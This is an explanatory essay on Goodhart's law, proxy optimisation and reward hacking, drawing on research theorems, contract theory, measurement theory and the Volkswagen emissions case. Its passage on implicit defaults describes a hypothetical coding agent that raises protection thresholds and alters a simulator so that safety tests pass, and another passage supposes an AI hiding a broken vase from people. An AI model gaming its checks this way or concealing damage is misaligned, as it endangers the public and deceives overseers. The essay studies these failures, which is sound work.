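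Optimisation leads to the last of these cases. If all feasible points in the budget example are equally likely, a and b have a correlation of −0.5, and the goal and proxy have a correlation of 0.5. Along the frontier, however, each extra unit of a means one less unit of b, and the proxy ranks the points in exactly the wrong order. A designer who tested the proxy on ordinary options would find it moderately accurate, but using it to choose among the best options would be worse than choosing at random.

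Decision analysts noticed this problem when equal weights became popular. *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions* examines how much value people lose by using incorrect weights when the attributes of their options are negatively correlated. Discarding options that are worse in every respect makes such correlations more likely, because each remaining option is better in some ways and worse in others.

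However, a negative correlation along the frontier does not alone determine the loss. Goal and proxy are also negatively correlated on the curved edge of the quarter-disc, at about −0.45 if every angle is equally likely, yet the point that scores highest on the proxy still achieves 80% of the possible value.

### When a higher proxy score can never mean a worse result

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask for a stronger guarantee, that increasing the proxy can never lower the goal. They work in reinforcement learning, where a system tries to earn reward by learning a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. Two reward functions are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. A reward function is trivial if it gives every policy the same score.

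Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If the clean rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, a proxy with rough weights of one point per room is safe, because any two rooms are worth more than any single room. The proxy stops being safe if a clean kitchen is worth 3, because cleaning only the kitchen is then better than cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth 2.5 together, but it earns one point instead of two.

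This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose again that the kitchen is worth 2. A robot that cleans only the kitchen earns 1 point and provides value 2. A robot that always cleans the attic, and also cleans the bedroom one day in ten, earns 1.1 points on average but provides an average value of only 1.15.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), two non-trivial reward functions are unhackable only if they are equivalent. This is because a policy's score is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, and stochastic policies can adjust these frequencies by small amounts. For example, if the goal is 2a + b and the proxy is a + 2b, adding one unit of b and removing 1.5 units of a raises the proxy by 0.5 and lowers the goal by 2. Such an exchange exists whenever the two functions give the components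 different relative weights.

The theorem still applies when bad policies are ruled out. It covers the set of all policies that score within some fixed distance of the best, and also the set of all nearly deterministic policies, because both sets still allow small adjustments in every direction.

The result changes if only a finite number of policies are available, such as all the deterministic policies in a finite environment. Skalse and colleagues show that every reward function then has another that is unhackable with respect to it but neither trivial nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in this theorem by adding the condition that the policies' action frequencies must not all lie on one line. The budget frontier shows why this condition is needed. If policies differ only in how they divide five units between a and b, a weighted sum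 of a and b can rank them only in one order, in the reverse order, or all equal, so a non-trivial proxy is either equivalent to the goal or reverses its ranking.

Other researchers use weaker requirements. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the definition "particularly strict" and proves unhackability for a set of just two policies, the optimised one and a reference policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, under which reward hacking occurs when optimising a correlated proxy produces a lower true reward than a reference policy does.

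The weaker standard distinguishes cases that the strict one treats alike. The functions 2a + b and a + 2b are hackable on both the quarter-disc and the budget, but compared with a starting point of 2 units each, optimising the proxy does harm only on the budget. Someone deciding whether to use a particular proxy will find that comparison more useful than knowing that some harmful exchange exists.

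### How likely a bad proxy is

These theorems prove that bad proxies or harmful exchanges exist, but not that anyone will encounter them. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking" and note that their definition also counts harmless cases. If a robot that was supposed to wash dishes solved climate change instead, it would score low on the proxy and high on the goal. That possibility makes the two reward functions hackable, even though training a robot to wash dishes is very unlikely to produce it.

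A reversal can also be small. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows this for a related problem, in which an agent has the right reward function but predicts the consequences of its actions slightly wrongly. Reversals are again almost unavoidable. But suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, the agent's probabilities for what happens next are off by at most one percentage point in total, and it plans about 11 steps ahead or fewer. Then no policy can be better than another by more than 1 unit of reward in the agent's model and worse by more than 1 unit in reality.

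Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that bad tradeoff proxies exist. To estimate the probability of getting one, we would need to know how likely training is to produce each possible proxy. They mention evidence that machine learning favours simple functions, but which functions count as simple depends on the language used to describe them.

The proxy's simplicity would matter a great deal on the quarter-disc. A weighted sum that gives a any positive weight never reaches the worst frontier point there. The proxy b + a³/100 does. It rises with both components, but small amounts of a add very little to it. It is hard to see why anyone would choose this proxy or why training would produce it. On the budget, though, a weighted sum reaches the worst point whenever it gives b more weight than a.

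Suppose, for illustration, that the proxy is a weighted sum and that every angle between counting only a and counting only b is equally likely. On the quarter-disc, the goal reaches 9.55 on average, and the chance that it ends below 6 is about 7%. On the budget, the chance that it ends at 5 is 50%. Real designers usually know something about which component matters more, so their chances should be better. But with a flat frontier, the result depends only on whether they correctly identify the component that gives the most value per unit of budget. If they get that wrong, a complete list won't protect the other components.

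## How accurate and detailed a specification must be

With the goal 1.1a + b and the proxy a + 1.1b, the optimiser put the whole budget into b, the wrong component, but lost only 0.5 of a possible 5.5. The loss was small because the proxy and goal nearly agreed on every way of dividing the budget. Such near-agreement always limits the loss if it holds in every state, but holding in most states does not guarantee this.

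### A proxy that is nearly right everywhere

Suppose M and G differ by at most ε (epsilon) in every state the optimiser can reach. Let s be the state with the highest proxy score and t the state with the highest goal value. Then:

1. G(s) ≥ M(s) − ε, because the proxy is accurate at s.
2. M(s) ≥ M(t), because s has the highest proxy score.
3. M(t) ≥ G(t) − ε, because the proxy is accurate at t.

Together these lines give

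G(s) ≥ G(t) − 2ε

Even unlimited optimisation of the proxy therefore leaves the goal within 2ε of its best possible value. The same derivation, with t as the starting state, shows that full optimisation can't lower the goal's value by more than 2ε.

In the budget example, the two functions never differ by more than 0.5, so the loss could have been at most 1. A larger ε weakens the guarantee. With the goal 2a + b and the proxy a + 2b, the difference can reach 5, so the loss is only guaranteed to be at most 10. This guarantee is useless because the goal can't exceed 10 anyway.

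Small errors add up when a system earns reward step by step. *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models* (2026) uses the fact that if each step's reward is wrong by at most η (eta), the total for any policy is wrong by at most H × η, where H is roughly the number of steps that count towards the total. If η is 0.01 and H is 100, the total is wrong by at most 1, so the policy that looks best falls short of the true best by at most 2. A system that plans ten times further ahead needs a reward ten times as accurate for the same guarantee.

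The hard part is knowing ε. It has to cover every reachable state, including states nobody has seen, and tests cover only a sample.

### A proxy that is right in most states

Cross and colleagues studied what happens when tests guarantee only that a proxy is usually right. They call a proxy catastrophic if optimising it hard enough always takes the goal to its lowest value.

Their simpler model has a finite number of states, each with a value between 0 and 1. In their example, an AI system controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. If both trains turn, they crash.

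| Setting of the switches | Value to people | Value to the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn | 0 | 1 |

The proxy is exactly right in three of the four states, but the optimiser chooses the fourth. Cross and colleagues prove that if no state is worth a perfect 1 to people, a proxy can be catastrophic even when it is wrong in only one state. A junction with 20 switches has about a million settings, and optimising a proxy that is right in all but one of them can still cause a crash.

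Perfect states give some protection against catastrophe, because a catastrophic proxy must also undervalue every one of them. Otherwise the optimiser could settle on one. If 1,000 of a million states are perfect and the goal takes at least three different values, a catastrophic proxy must contain at least 1,001 errors, which is still an error rate of only about 0.1%.

In the other model, a state is a list of n numbers between 0 and 1, such as the positions of objects in a room. Goal and proxy are continuous, and each reaches both 0 and 1 somewhere. Testers draw states at random and accept the proxy if the chance of an error larger than α is below β. However small α and β are, Cross and colleagues can construct a catastrophic proxy that passes:

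1. Start with the goal itself, and trim its extreme values slightly so that no state scores quite 1.
2. At the worst state, add a spike that rises to 1.
3. Somewhere else, add a dip that falls to 0, so that the proxy covers the full scale.
4. Make the spike and the dip so narrow that random tests almost never land on them.

Narrow spikes are easy to miss when states have many dimensions. If testers draw states evenly, a spike with a radius of 0.1 covers a fifth of a one-dimensional world but only about one state in four billion in a ten-dimensional one. A strong optimiser finds the spike anyway, because it searches for the highest score instead of sampling at random.

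Cross and colleagues concede that this proxy is not natural, and that most natural proxies that pass a strict test would probably serve people well. Ordinary training would not place a spike exactly at the worst state. But a spike at a random state would also be very harmful, because the outcome would be no better on average than a state picked at random, and most arrangements of matter are useless to people.

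Testers can also check the states they fear most, but even if they check the worst state itself, a spike in the error right beside it can still bring the goal arbitrarily close to its minimum. To rule that out, they need a limit on how quickly the error can change between neighbouring states. They could then test a grid of states to get a guarantee that holds everywhere, but ten grid points per dimension would mean ten billion tests in a ten-dimensional world.

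### How much information a safe proxy needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) derives a minimum for how much a specification must contain when the objective depends only on outcomes. In the paper's model, a designer fixes a proxy, and a highly capable agent then learns how its environment works and maximises the proxy. The designer's true reward for each outcome lies between −1 and 1.

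They define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines:

- **Uninformed behaviour:** The agent acts without knowing anything about its environment or what people want. A robot with an untrained controller falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless.
- **An uninformed objective:** A highly capable agent pursues an arbitrary goal. It may rearrange the world into something that people can't live in.

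Marklund and colleagues assume that the second baseline is far worse than the first and close to zero on their scale. They place a safety threshold between the two and call any average performance below it catastrophic.

The minimum also depends on attainability. The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that understood its environment could bring the outcome about, averaged over the environments it might be in. Let p be the attainability of the most attainable outcome, v the safety threshold, and b the average result of pursuing an arbitrary goal plus half its standard deviation. A proxy that keeps average performance at or above v must then carry at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

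(1/p) × [v log₂(v/b) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − b))]

The factor 1/p appears because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable. If each has a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable, the proxy has to rank about a billion good outcomes near the top before the agent is likely to find one it can reach. The expression in square brackets is roughly the information needed for each outcome.

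Suppose the threshold is 0.5, b is 0.001 and attainability is one in a billion. The expression in brackets is then about 4 bits, so the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which any laptop can store. Collecting that much information from human raters who choose between two answers would take at least 4 billion choices, because each choice supplies at most one bit. Written text can supply information much faster.

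The minimum depends far more on attainability here than on b. Making b a billion times smaller would raise the minimum only from 4 billion bits to 19 billion, while making attainability a billion times smaller would make the minimum a billion times larger.

### When the minimum becomes prohibitive

Marklund and colleagues give a much larger figure for a coding agent. In their example, an outcome is the whole future record of prompts, data and logs. They suppose that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the designer might need to list millions or billions of outcomes.

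But describing an outcome in full usually takes far more information than the formula requires. The formula depends on how hard it is to pick out a safe outcome, which is easier when many outcomes are safe. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, picking out a safe one takes about 10 bits, however long its full description is. For the expression in brackets to reach a terabyte with a threshold of 0.5, b would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion.

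The fraction of possible camera image sequences that show a world worth living in could be that small, because nearly all of them are meaningless static. But a designer could exclude the static with one short rule. The theorem doesn't allow for such rules because it assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent. Under that assumption, two futures that differ in a single log entry would have unrelated values, and the designer would have to evaluate each one separately.

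Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version of their result. It groups outcomes into cells, where all outcomes in a cell have the same reward and the rewards of different cells are independent. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the chance that the agent can reach any outcome in the most attainable cell.

They argue that this hardly helps, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. In a world without chance, if the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable, the cell is no more attainable than a single outcome. The assumption is reasonable for outcomes that are almost identical, but it fails for broader groups. Suppose an agent runs an electricity grid, and a cell contains every future in which the grid runs safely all year. The weather differs across those futures, and only the ones with next year's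 actual weather are attainable. The agent may therefore have an excellent chance of reaching some outcome in the cell even though it has almost no chance of reaching any particular one.

Suppose each outcome again has a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable, but independently of the others in its cell. The minimum then falls from 4 billion bits to about 4,000 if each cell contains a million outcomes, and to about 6 if each contains a billion.

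Six bits may not be enough, because the theorem gives only the amount below which safety is impossible, and designers could need far more. The theorem establishes that capable agents need an impractically detailed proxy if people's values follow no pattern that an agent could learn. How much detail they need when values do follow patterns remains open.

The theorem also assumes that the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent could do better by asking about outcomes it is unsure of and accepting corrections as it works. The designer would then judge only the outcomes that come up, instead of planning for every possible environment. They also prove that a suitably limited agent can improve on uninformed behaviour even with a very sparse proxy.

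### Why contracts are incomplete

Contract writers have faced the same problem for much longer. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, a revised Nobel lecture, observes that actual contracts "are poorly worded, ambiguous, and leave out important things". In one example, a power plant built beside a coal mine needs pure coal, but coal can contain so many impurities that the two firms can't say in advance what "pure" means. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the contract may allow the mine to supply it. The plant can ask for new terms, but the mine can charge a high price for them because coal from elsewhere is expensive to transport.

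Hart and Sanford Grossman, and later Hart and John Moore, argued that the owner of an asset has the right to decide what the contract leaves out about it. If the plant buys the mine in advance, it can order coal with less ash. However, the mine's manager then has less reason to come up with new ideas, because the manager needs permission to try them and may have to share the gains. Ownership gives somebody the authority to fill the gaps in the contract, but it doesn't make the description of pure coal more complete.

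*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* lists other reasons for gaps in contracts besides the cost of foreseeing and writing down every circumstance. Some terms would be too expensive for a court to enforce, or depend on facts no court could verify. People also leave some gaps on purpose because they expect to know more later. Even a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 is incomplete, because the buyer doesn't mean to pay for rotten peas but the contract doesn't say so.

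Economists disagree about how far these costs explain incomplete contracts. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argued that the cost of foreseeing or describing events need not prevent an optimal contract, as long as the parties can forecast the probabilities of their possible payoffs. On this view, the plant and the mine need not foresee ash, as long as they foresee that some impurity might cost the plant a certain amount and what it might cost the mine to remove it. Hart and Moore (1999), in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts*, replied with a model meant to give incompleteness a rigorous basis. Tirole (1999) described a possible divide between economists who build simple models of incomplete contracts and others who question their foundations.

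Maskin and Tirole's argument suggests that a specification might not need to name every component if people can predict how much they stand to gain or lose. But this replaces part of the problem of description with a problem of measurement, because somebody still has to find out what an event is worth once it happens, and the parties may have reasons to misreport it.

### How courts and custom fill the gaps

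Contracts work despite their gaps partly because people also consider consequences that the contract doesn't mention. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* illustrates this with a robot that earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. The robot knocks over a vase in its path because its reward doesn't account for vases. A person with the same contract would walk around the vase, knowing that the employer might charge them for the damage or dismiss them, and would probably also feel guilty about breaking it.

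Lawyers call such unwritten obligations implied terms. Some come from custom, and courts supply others when a contract's wording doesn't settle what it requires. Both sides benefit, because the employer doesn't have to list everything fragile, and the worker can expect a court to reject unreasonable demands, such as finishing the job after the employer has locked the door.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust method of aligning AI will need outside norms of this kind. They don't think designers can write the norms into the reward, because the right action depends on the situation. Breaking the vase may be acceptable if the boxes contain urgent medical supplies, but not if the patients consider the vase sacred. They propose that AI systems learn to predict which actions a community would condemn, and penalize those actions when choosing what to do.

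This would greatly shorten the list a designer has to write. But predicted condemnation is itself a proxy. If the system counts only the criticism it expects to receive, it can reduce the penalty by hiding the broken vase. To prevent this, it would have to predict what people would think if they knew what had happened, and give that more weight than the reward for moving boxes. Courts and employers also penalize some of the people who ignore implied terms, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accept that such outside penalties would be hard to apply to machines.

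### What designers can leave unsaid

AnthonyMouse's suggestion to list only the important and difficult components relies on the rest turning out right without being listed. Everyday experience suggests that they often do. An engineer who designs a spaceship for her own use doesn't need to write down that its walls should not be poisonous, because she would not think of using poisonous walls, and if she did, she would reject the idea at once.

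*Don't want Goodhart*, the forum post that recommends adding variables, takes the opposite view. Its example is someone who optimises a picture of a burger and then wonders why hungry people remain unfed. According to the post, if feeding them mattered, someone should have specified it. That is a fair criticism of a badly stated task, but nobody can follow it as a general rule because the list of obvious things to specify is endless.

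Which advice is better depends largely on who pursues the goal. AnthonyMouse argues that people who set targets for themselves can also neglect what they don't measure, but they notice when things go badly wrong and can change course. When a distant authority sets the target, the people who see the damage can't change the target. Someone else may also exploit whatever the authority took for granted.

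In the coal contract, for example, the mine might have supplied low-ash coal by default for years because it happened to dig clean coal. It stops doing so once dirtier coal becomes cheaper, because it keeps the savings while the plant pays for the ash. A firm that owned both would have no reason to accept higher ash costs in exchange for cheaper coal.

Defaults can also fail when nobody intends to exploit them, because they depend on how people usually work. Marklund and colleagues imagine a utility that rewards a coding agent for reducing power cuts and passing simulated safety tests. Most of the cuts happen because protective equipment shuts down when a sensor reading crosses a threshold. The agent raises the thresholds and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass, which creates a serious risk of a major blackout. A human engineer with the same instructions would probably leave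 the thresholds alone, so the utility might never think to mention them.

The utility can forbid this trick once it knows about it. Marklund and colleagues point out that designers can usually rule out any single failure they have identified, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance. A short list is therefore safest when the optimiser uses familiar methods and someone who notices a missing component has the authority to add it before the damage is done.

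## What physical measurement can and cannot deliver

A complete list of components is useful only if you can measure how much of each one an option provides. In a comment replying to AnthonyMouse, Godelski argued that nobody can measure even length exactly. Whether that defeats the idea of a complete specification depends on what counts as a measurement, and on what happens to the errors when someone optimises the measured number.

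### Which numbers carry information

Numbers have properties that the things they describe may lack. For example, 60 is twice 30, but an object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C. In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 140 and 86, a ratio of about 1.6.

The representational theory of measurement explains which properties of the numbers in a measurement are meaningful. David Krantz, Duncan Luce, Patrick Suppes and Amos Tversky set it out in *Foundations of Measurement* (1971). The theory starts from comparisons people can make without numbers, such as laying two rods side by side to see which is longer, or end to end to see whether together they match a third. A scale of length assigns numbers to rods so that longer rods get larger numbers, and two rods laid end to end get the sum of their numbers. Mathematicians call an assignment that preserves such relations a homomorphism.

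Usually many different assignments preserve the relations equally well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales in 1946 by how far one can change the numbers without losing information. Three of his types matter here:

- **Ordinal:** only the order means anything, so any recoding that keeps the order is equally good. The Mohs scale, which ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by which of them scratch which, is ordinal.
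- **Interval:** differences are also meaningful, but the unit and the zero point are arbitrary. Celsius and Fahrenheit are interval scales.
- **Ratio:** the zero point is fixed and only the unit is arbitrary, so ratios are meaningful too. Length, mass, duration and temperature in kelvins are on ratio scales.

Rizza (2025), in *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry*, gives a recipe that shows how little information an ordinal number can contain. A researcher asks someone to rank items by preference, and gives the first item considered any positive number r. The second item gets r + 1/2 if the person prefers it to the first, and r/2 if not. With r = 4, the worse and better items get 4 and 4.5 if the worse one comes first, but 2 and 4 if the better one does. The gap is four times as large in the second case, although the preference is the same.

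An attribute that has only an ordinal scale may get a better one when people find new procedures. The scratch test only ranks minerals by hardness, but *Notes to Measurement in Science* mentions other hardness tests that produce ratio scales.

### Why weights need more than an order

Suppose inspectors grade hospitals on cleanliness and food as poor, fair or good, and code these grades as 1, 2 and 3. Hospital A scores 2 and 2. Hospital B scores 1 and 3. Their averages are equal, but this depends on the number that stands for "good":

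| Code for "good" | Average of A | Average of B | Higher average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2 | 1.75 | A |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | Neither |
| 10 | 2 | 5.5 | B |

All three codes keep the grades in order, so if the grades are only ordinal, they give no reason to prefer one code over another. Whether "Hospital B is better on average" is true depends on which code is used, and *Measurement and Measurement Theory*, an encyclopedia article, observes that science has little use for claims whose truth depends on the choice of scale.

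This is a problem for a complete specification, which has to trade components off at the same rates as the goal, because ordinal grades contain no rates. Inspectors who average the grades set a rate when they choose a numerical code for them, perhaps without noticing. Under any order-preserving code, the average rises with both components, so it is a tradeoff proxy, and optimising it can lead to a bad point on the frontier. All such codes give the same ranking of two hospitals only when one is at least as good as the other on both components.

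Interval scales are enough for weighted sums. If a specification gives 2 points per degree Celsius, it can give 1.11 points per degree Fahrenheit instead. Moving the zero point adds the same amount to every option's score, so the ranking does not change.

Multiplying measurements gives a meaningful ranking only if they are on ratio scales, which have a non-arbitrary zero. Suppose a spaceship's value is its speed multiplied by its safety. A ship with speed 1 and safety 5 is worth 5, and a ship with speed 2 and safety 2 is worth 4. If the zero point for safety is arbitrary, adding 10 to both safety figures is equally valid. The ships would then be worth 15 and 24, and the ranking would reverse.

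Even the best measurement scales don't determine how much weight each quantity should get in a decision. An engineer who knows a ship's range in kilometres and its mass in kilograms still doesn't know how many extra kilometres of range would justify an extra kilogram of mass.

In 1964, Luce and the statistician John Tukey introduced conjoint measurement, which derives scales and weights together from people's rankings of whole combinations. If a patient considers a hospital with fair cleanliness and fair food exactly equal to one with poor cleanliness and good food, then for that patient the step from poor to fair cleanliness is worth as much as the step from fair to good food. More comparisons of this kind give every step a size in a common unit. The method works only if the rankings fit a regular pattern. For example, the patient's preference between two levels of cleanliness must not depend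 on the food.

The components can be combined in ways other than addition. Rizza describes an example in which psychologists ranked how well rats solved problems under different combinations of hunger, food reward and earlier learning. Their model added the values for hunger and reward, then multiplied the sum by the value for learning.

Conjoint measurement replaces the arbitrary code in the hospital grades with the judgements of a particular patient, but it does not establish whether those judgements match the goal.

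### From a reading to a result

Rizza defends the representational theory against several critics but accepts that it does not cover calibration and error. In *A structural interpretation of measurement and some related epistemological issues*, Mari, Carbone and colleagues go further and argue that constructing a scale is only a precondition for measuring, because someone still has to find out where a particular object belongs on it.

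Metrologists, who specialize in measurement, distinguish an instrument's reading from the result of the measurement. The reading is a state of the instrument, such as the digits on its display. The result is a claim about the object, such as "this stone weighs 20 grams, give or take 1 gram". Mari and colleagues point out that the measurand, the quantity the measurer wants to know, generally differs from the quantity the instrument interacts with.

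Astronomers who weigh a pair of stars orbiting each other provide an extreme case. They can't put the stars on a balance, so they observe the stars' positions over many years. They work out the distance r between the stars and the time T they take to complete an orbit, then calculate their total mass:

M = 4π²r³/(GT²)

G is the gravitational constant. The formula cubes the distance, so a distance that is 1% too large makes the calculated mass about 3% too large.

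To turn readings into results, metrologists calibrate the instrument by comparing its readings with standards of known value. They compare those standards with better ones and estimate the uncertainty each step leaves. If the sources of uncertainty are independent, the total uncertainty is the square root of the sum of the squared uncertainties, so uncertainties of 3 mm and 4 mm give 5 mm.

Even a perfect instrument leaves some uncertainty, because the description of the quantity being measured is incomplete. Metrologists call this definitional uncertainty. If the air near a room's ceiling is two degrees warmer than the air near its floor, "the temperature of the room" doesn't refer to a single number. A better thermometer won't help until someone specifies a height or asks for an average.

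Nobody can remove this uncertainty completely. The philosopher Paul Teller, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, uses the example of the speed of sound in air. Talking about "the speed of sound in air" means assuming that the air has uniform composition, temperature and pressure, and a description without any such simplification would need endless detail. The coal contract had a larger gap of the same kind, because the two firms couldn't say in advance what "pure" meant. In the room example, though, everyone can see that the disagreement is at most two degrees.

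### How anyone could check the first thermometers

Calibration requires a trusted standard, and the first thermometers had none. Testing whether mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter requires a thermometer that already works. Philosophers call this the problem of coordination. It mattered in practice because different fluids expand in different patterns, so two thermometers containing different fluids can agree in freezing water and in boiling water but disagree in between.

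The physicist Ernst Mach argued that there is no fact about which fluid expands most evenly, so scientists must choose one by convention. In *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, Tal (2013) replies that experiments constrained the choice. When scientists settled on air in the mid-nineteenth century, they relied on detailed work showing that some fluids gave more reproducible results than others.

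Tal also describes Hasok Chang's account of how such standards develop. People started with a rough sense of hot and cold and used it to judge the first instruments. Those instruments were more consistent than the sense of touch, so people used them to correct it. With better instruments, people could test theories about heat more precisely, and the improved theories helped them build still better instruments.

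Scientists can check one instrument against another that relies on different assumptions. For example, they can calibrate a mercury thermometer against a gas thermometer without assuming anything about how mercury expands. Metrologists similarly compare atomic clocks to see whether they differ by more than their stated uncertainties allow.

Physical measurement is reliable because methods that are unlikely to fail in the same way agree with each other. All the instruments could still share a bias, but that becomes less likely as the methods become more varied.

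### Measuring distance with light

A laser rangefinder sends a pulse of light to an object, detects the reflection and measures the time t in between. It then calculates the distance:

d = ct/(2n)

Here c is the speed of light in a vacuum and n is the refractive index of air, the factor by which air slows light. The 2 accounts for the light travelling out and back. Light covers about 30 cm in a nanosecond (a billionth of a second), so a one-nanosecond timing error changes the calculated distance by about 15 cm.

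Godelski is right that the rangefinder doesn't measure length directly, since it times light. But since 1983, scientists have defined the metre as the distance light travels in a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second, so the rangefinder follows the definition of the metre more closely than a tape measure does.

The physicist Percy Bridgman argued in 1927 that length measured with rulers and length measured with timed pulses are, strictly speaking, different concepts. But he accepted using one name for both as long as the results agree within experimental error.

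Several kinds of error affect the rangefinder, and they need different remedies:

- **Air:** its refractive index is about 1.00027, so ignoring it would overstate a distance of one kilometre by about 27 cm. A model that uses the air's temperature, pressure and humidity removes most of this error. If the temperature in the model is wrong by one degree, about 1 mm remains.
- **Noise:** suppose the timing of each pulse varies randomly by about a nanosecond. The average of 10,000 pulses varies by only a hundredth of that, or 1.5 mm. Averaging doesn't correct a wrong refractive index, because every pulse travels through the same air.
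- **Definition:** if a stone wall is uneven by 1 cm where the laser hits it, "the distance to the wall" is uncertain by about 1 cm until someone says which part of the wall counts.

Quantum mechanics adds two further limits. Light arrives as separate photons at slightly random times, which blurs the timing of a weak pulse, but brighter or more numerous pulses reduce this blur. The other limit is Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which no instrument can overcome. If Δx is the uncertainty in an object's position and Δp the uncertainty in its momentum (its mass times its velocity), then

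Δx × Δp ≥ ħ/2

The constant ħ is about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. If the position of a one-kilogram object is known to within a nanometre, its speed must be uncertain by at least 5 × 10⁻²⁶ metres per second. At that speed, the object would take about 600 million years to move one nanometre. For anything people normally weigh or measure, this uncertainty is far smaller than the other errors.

### The analogy with Heisenberg's principle

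Goodhart's law is sometimes compared to the uncertainty principle. Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026) develop the comparison in most detail in *Photons = Tokens*, a paper on the physical and economic limits of AI computation. They use a popular picture of the principle, in which the photon used to locate a particle also knocks it off course. They argue that pressure on a metric similarly disturbs its relationship to the objective.

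Litowitz and colleagues concede that the two principles are not identical. In quantum mechanics, reducing the uncertainty in position below a certain level forces the uncertainty in momentum up. Their model of Goodhart's law is essentially the earlier example of the 100 applicants. It has no such tradeoff, because selecting harder increases the real gain and the error in a fixed proportion.

The analogy has two more serious problems. First, choosing an applicant changes neither the applicant's ability nor the mark, so the model contains no disturbance. Second, the paper treats ħ as a property of the measuring apparatus, comparable to the noise in a proxy, although it says earlier that the uncertainty principle comes from quantum states, not the apparatus. ħ is fixed, whereas examiners can reduce the noise in their marks by setting a longer exam.

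The analogy with measurements that disturb a physical system fits better when people change their behaviour to raise a score, but even then the measurement itself need not cause the change. Chicago's schools, for example, already gave the same test before the reforms that led to more cheating. The analogy therefore gives no reason to think that Goodhart's law follows from the physics of measurement.

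### Does indirect measurement make Goodhart's law unavoidable?

Godelski is right that every measurement of length relies on a model and that none is exact. But it doesn't follow that optimising a measured length must go badly, because the outcome also depends on how large the errors are and whether optimisation makes them larger.

If a builder uses a rangefinder accurate to 3 mm to choose the longest of a thousand beams, the chosen beam is at most 6 mm shorter than the longest one, by the earlier 2ε bound.

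Random errors usually do much less harm than this. Suppose a factory wants the longest of 100 steel bars. The bars' lengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 mm, and the measurement errors follow one with a standard deviation of 0.01 mm. By the formula used for the applicants, the measured length of the winning bar overstates its true length by about 0.000025 mm on average. The regressional mechanism still operates, but its effect is too small to matter. Error made up half of the winning applicant's mark because the exam was noisy, not because it was indirect.

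These reassurances fail if the optimiser can change the error. Suppose a town pays a contractor for each metre of tunnel and checks the length with a rangefinder. The contractor could place a block of glass in the beam. Light travels about a third slower in glass than in air, so every 10 cm of glass adds about 5 cm to the calculated length. The rangefinder's clock would still be accurate, but its formula for length assumes that the light travels only through air.

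Tests in an ordinary tunnel might have shown that the rangefinder was accurate to 3 mm. To know the largest possible error now, the town would have to consider everything the contractor might put in the beam. It would be easier to measure the tunnel with a tape, which the glass would not affect.

### The Volkswagen emissions tests

American regulators test a new car's emissions in a laboratory, where the car runs on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) compared such laboratory results with emissions on the road. The researchers fitted three diesel cars with portable instruments and drove them on set routes in California.

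The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, commissioned the study from researchers at West Virginia University. According to a timeline by the university's engine research centre, CAFEE (2019), the council wanted to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could achieve low emissions.

The report calls the cars Vehicles A, B and C. West Virginia Public Broadcasting's *WVU Researchers Help Bust Volkswagen for Pollution Violations* identifies the three as a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5, and says that only the Volkswagens had high emissions, so Vehicle C was the BMW. The table gives average emissions of nitrogen oxides, a group of air pollutants, in grams per kilometre. The legal limit was 0.043.

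| Test | Vehicle A | Vehicle B | Vehicle C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory certification test | 0.022 | 0.016 | Not reported |
| Highway | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| City, Los Angeles | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.07 |
| Steep rural roads | 1.51 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| City, San Diego | 1.48 | 0.68 | Not tested |
| City, San Francisco | Not tested | 0.82 | 0.05 |

In the laboratory, both Volkswagens emitted about half the limit or less. On the road, Thompson and colleagues found that one Volkswagen (Vehicle A) emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other (Vehicle B) 5 to 20 times. The BMW (Vehicle C) stayed close to the limit except on the steep roads, where it emitted about ten times the limit. Real driving can therefore raise emissions without any cheating, but the BMW's results on the other routes make it hard to explain the Volkswagens' results that way.

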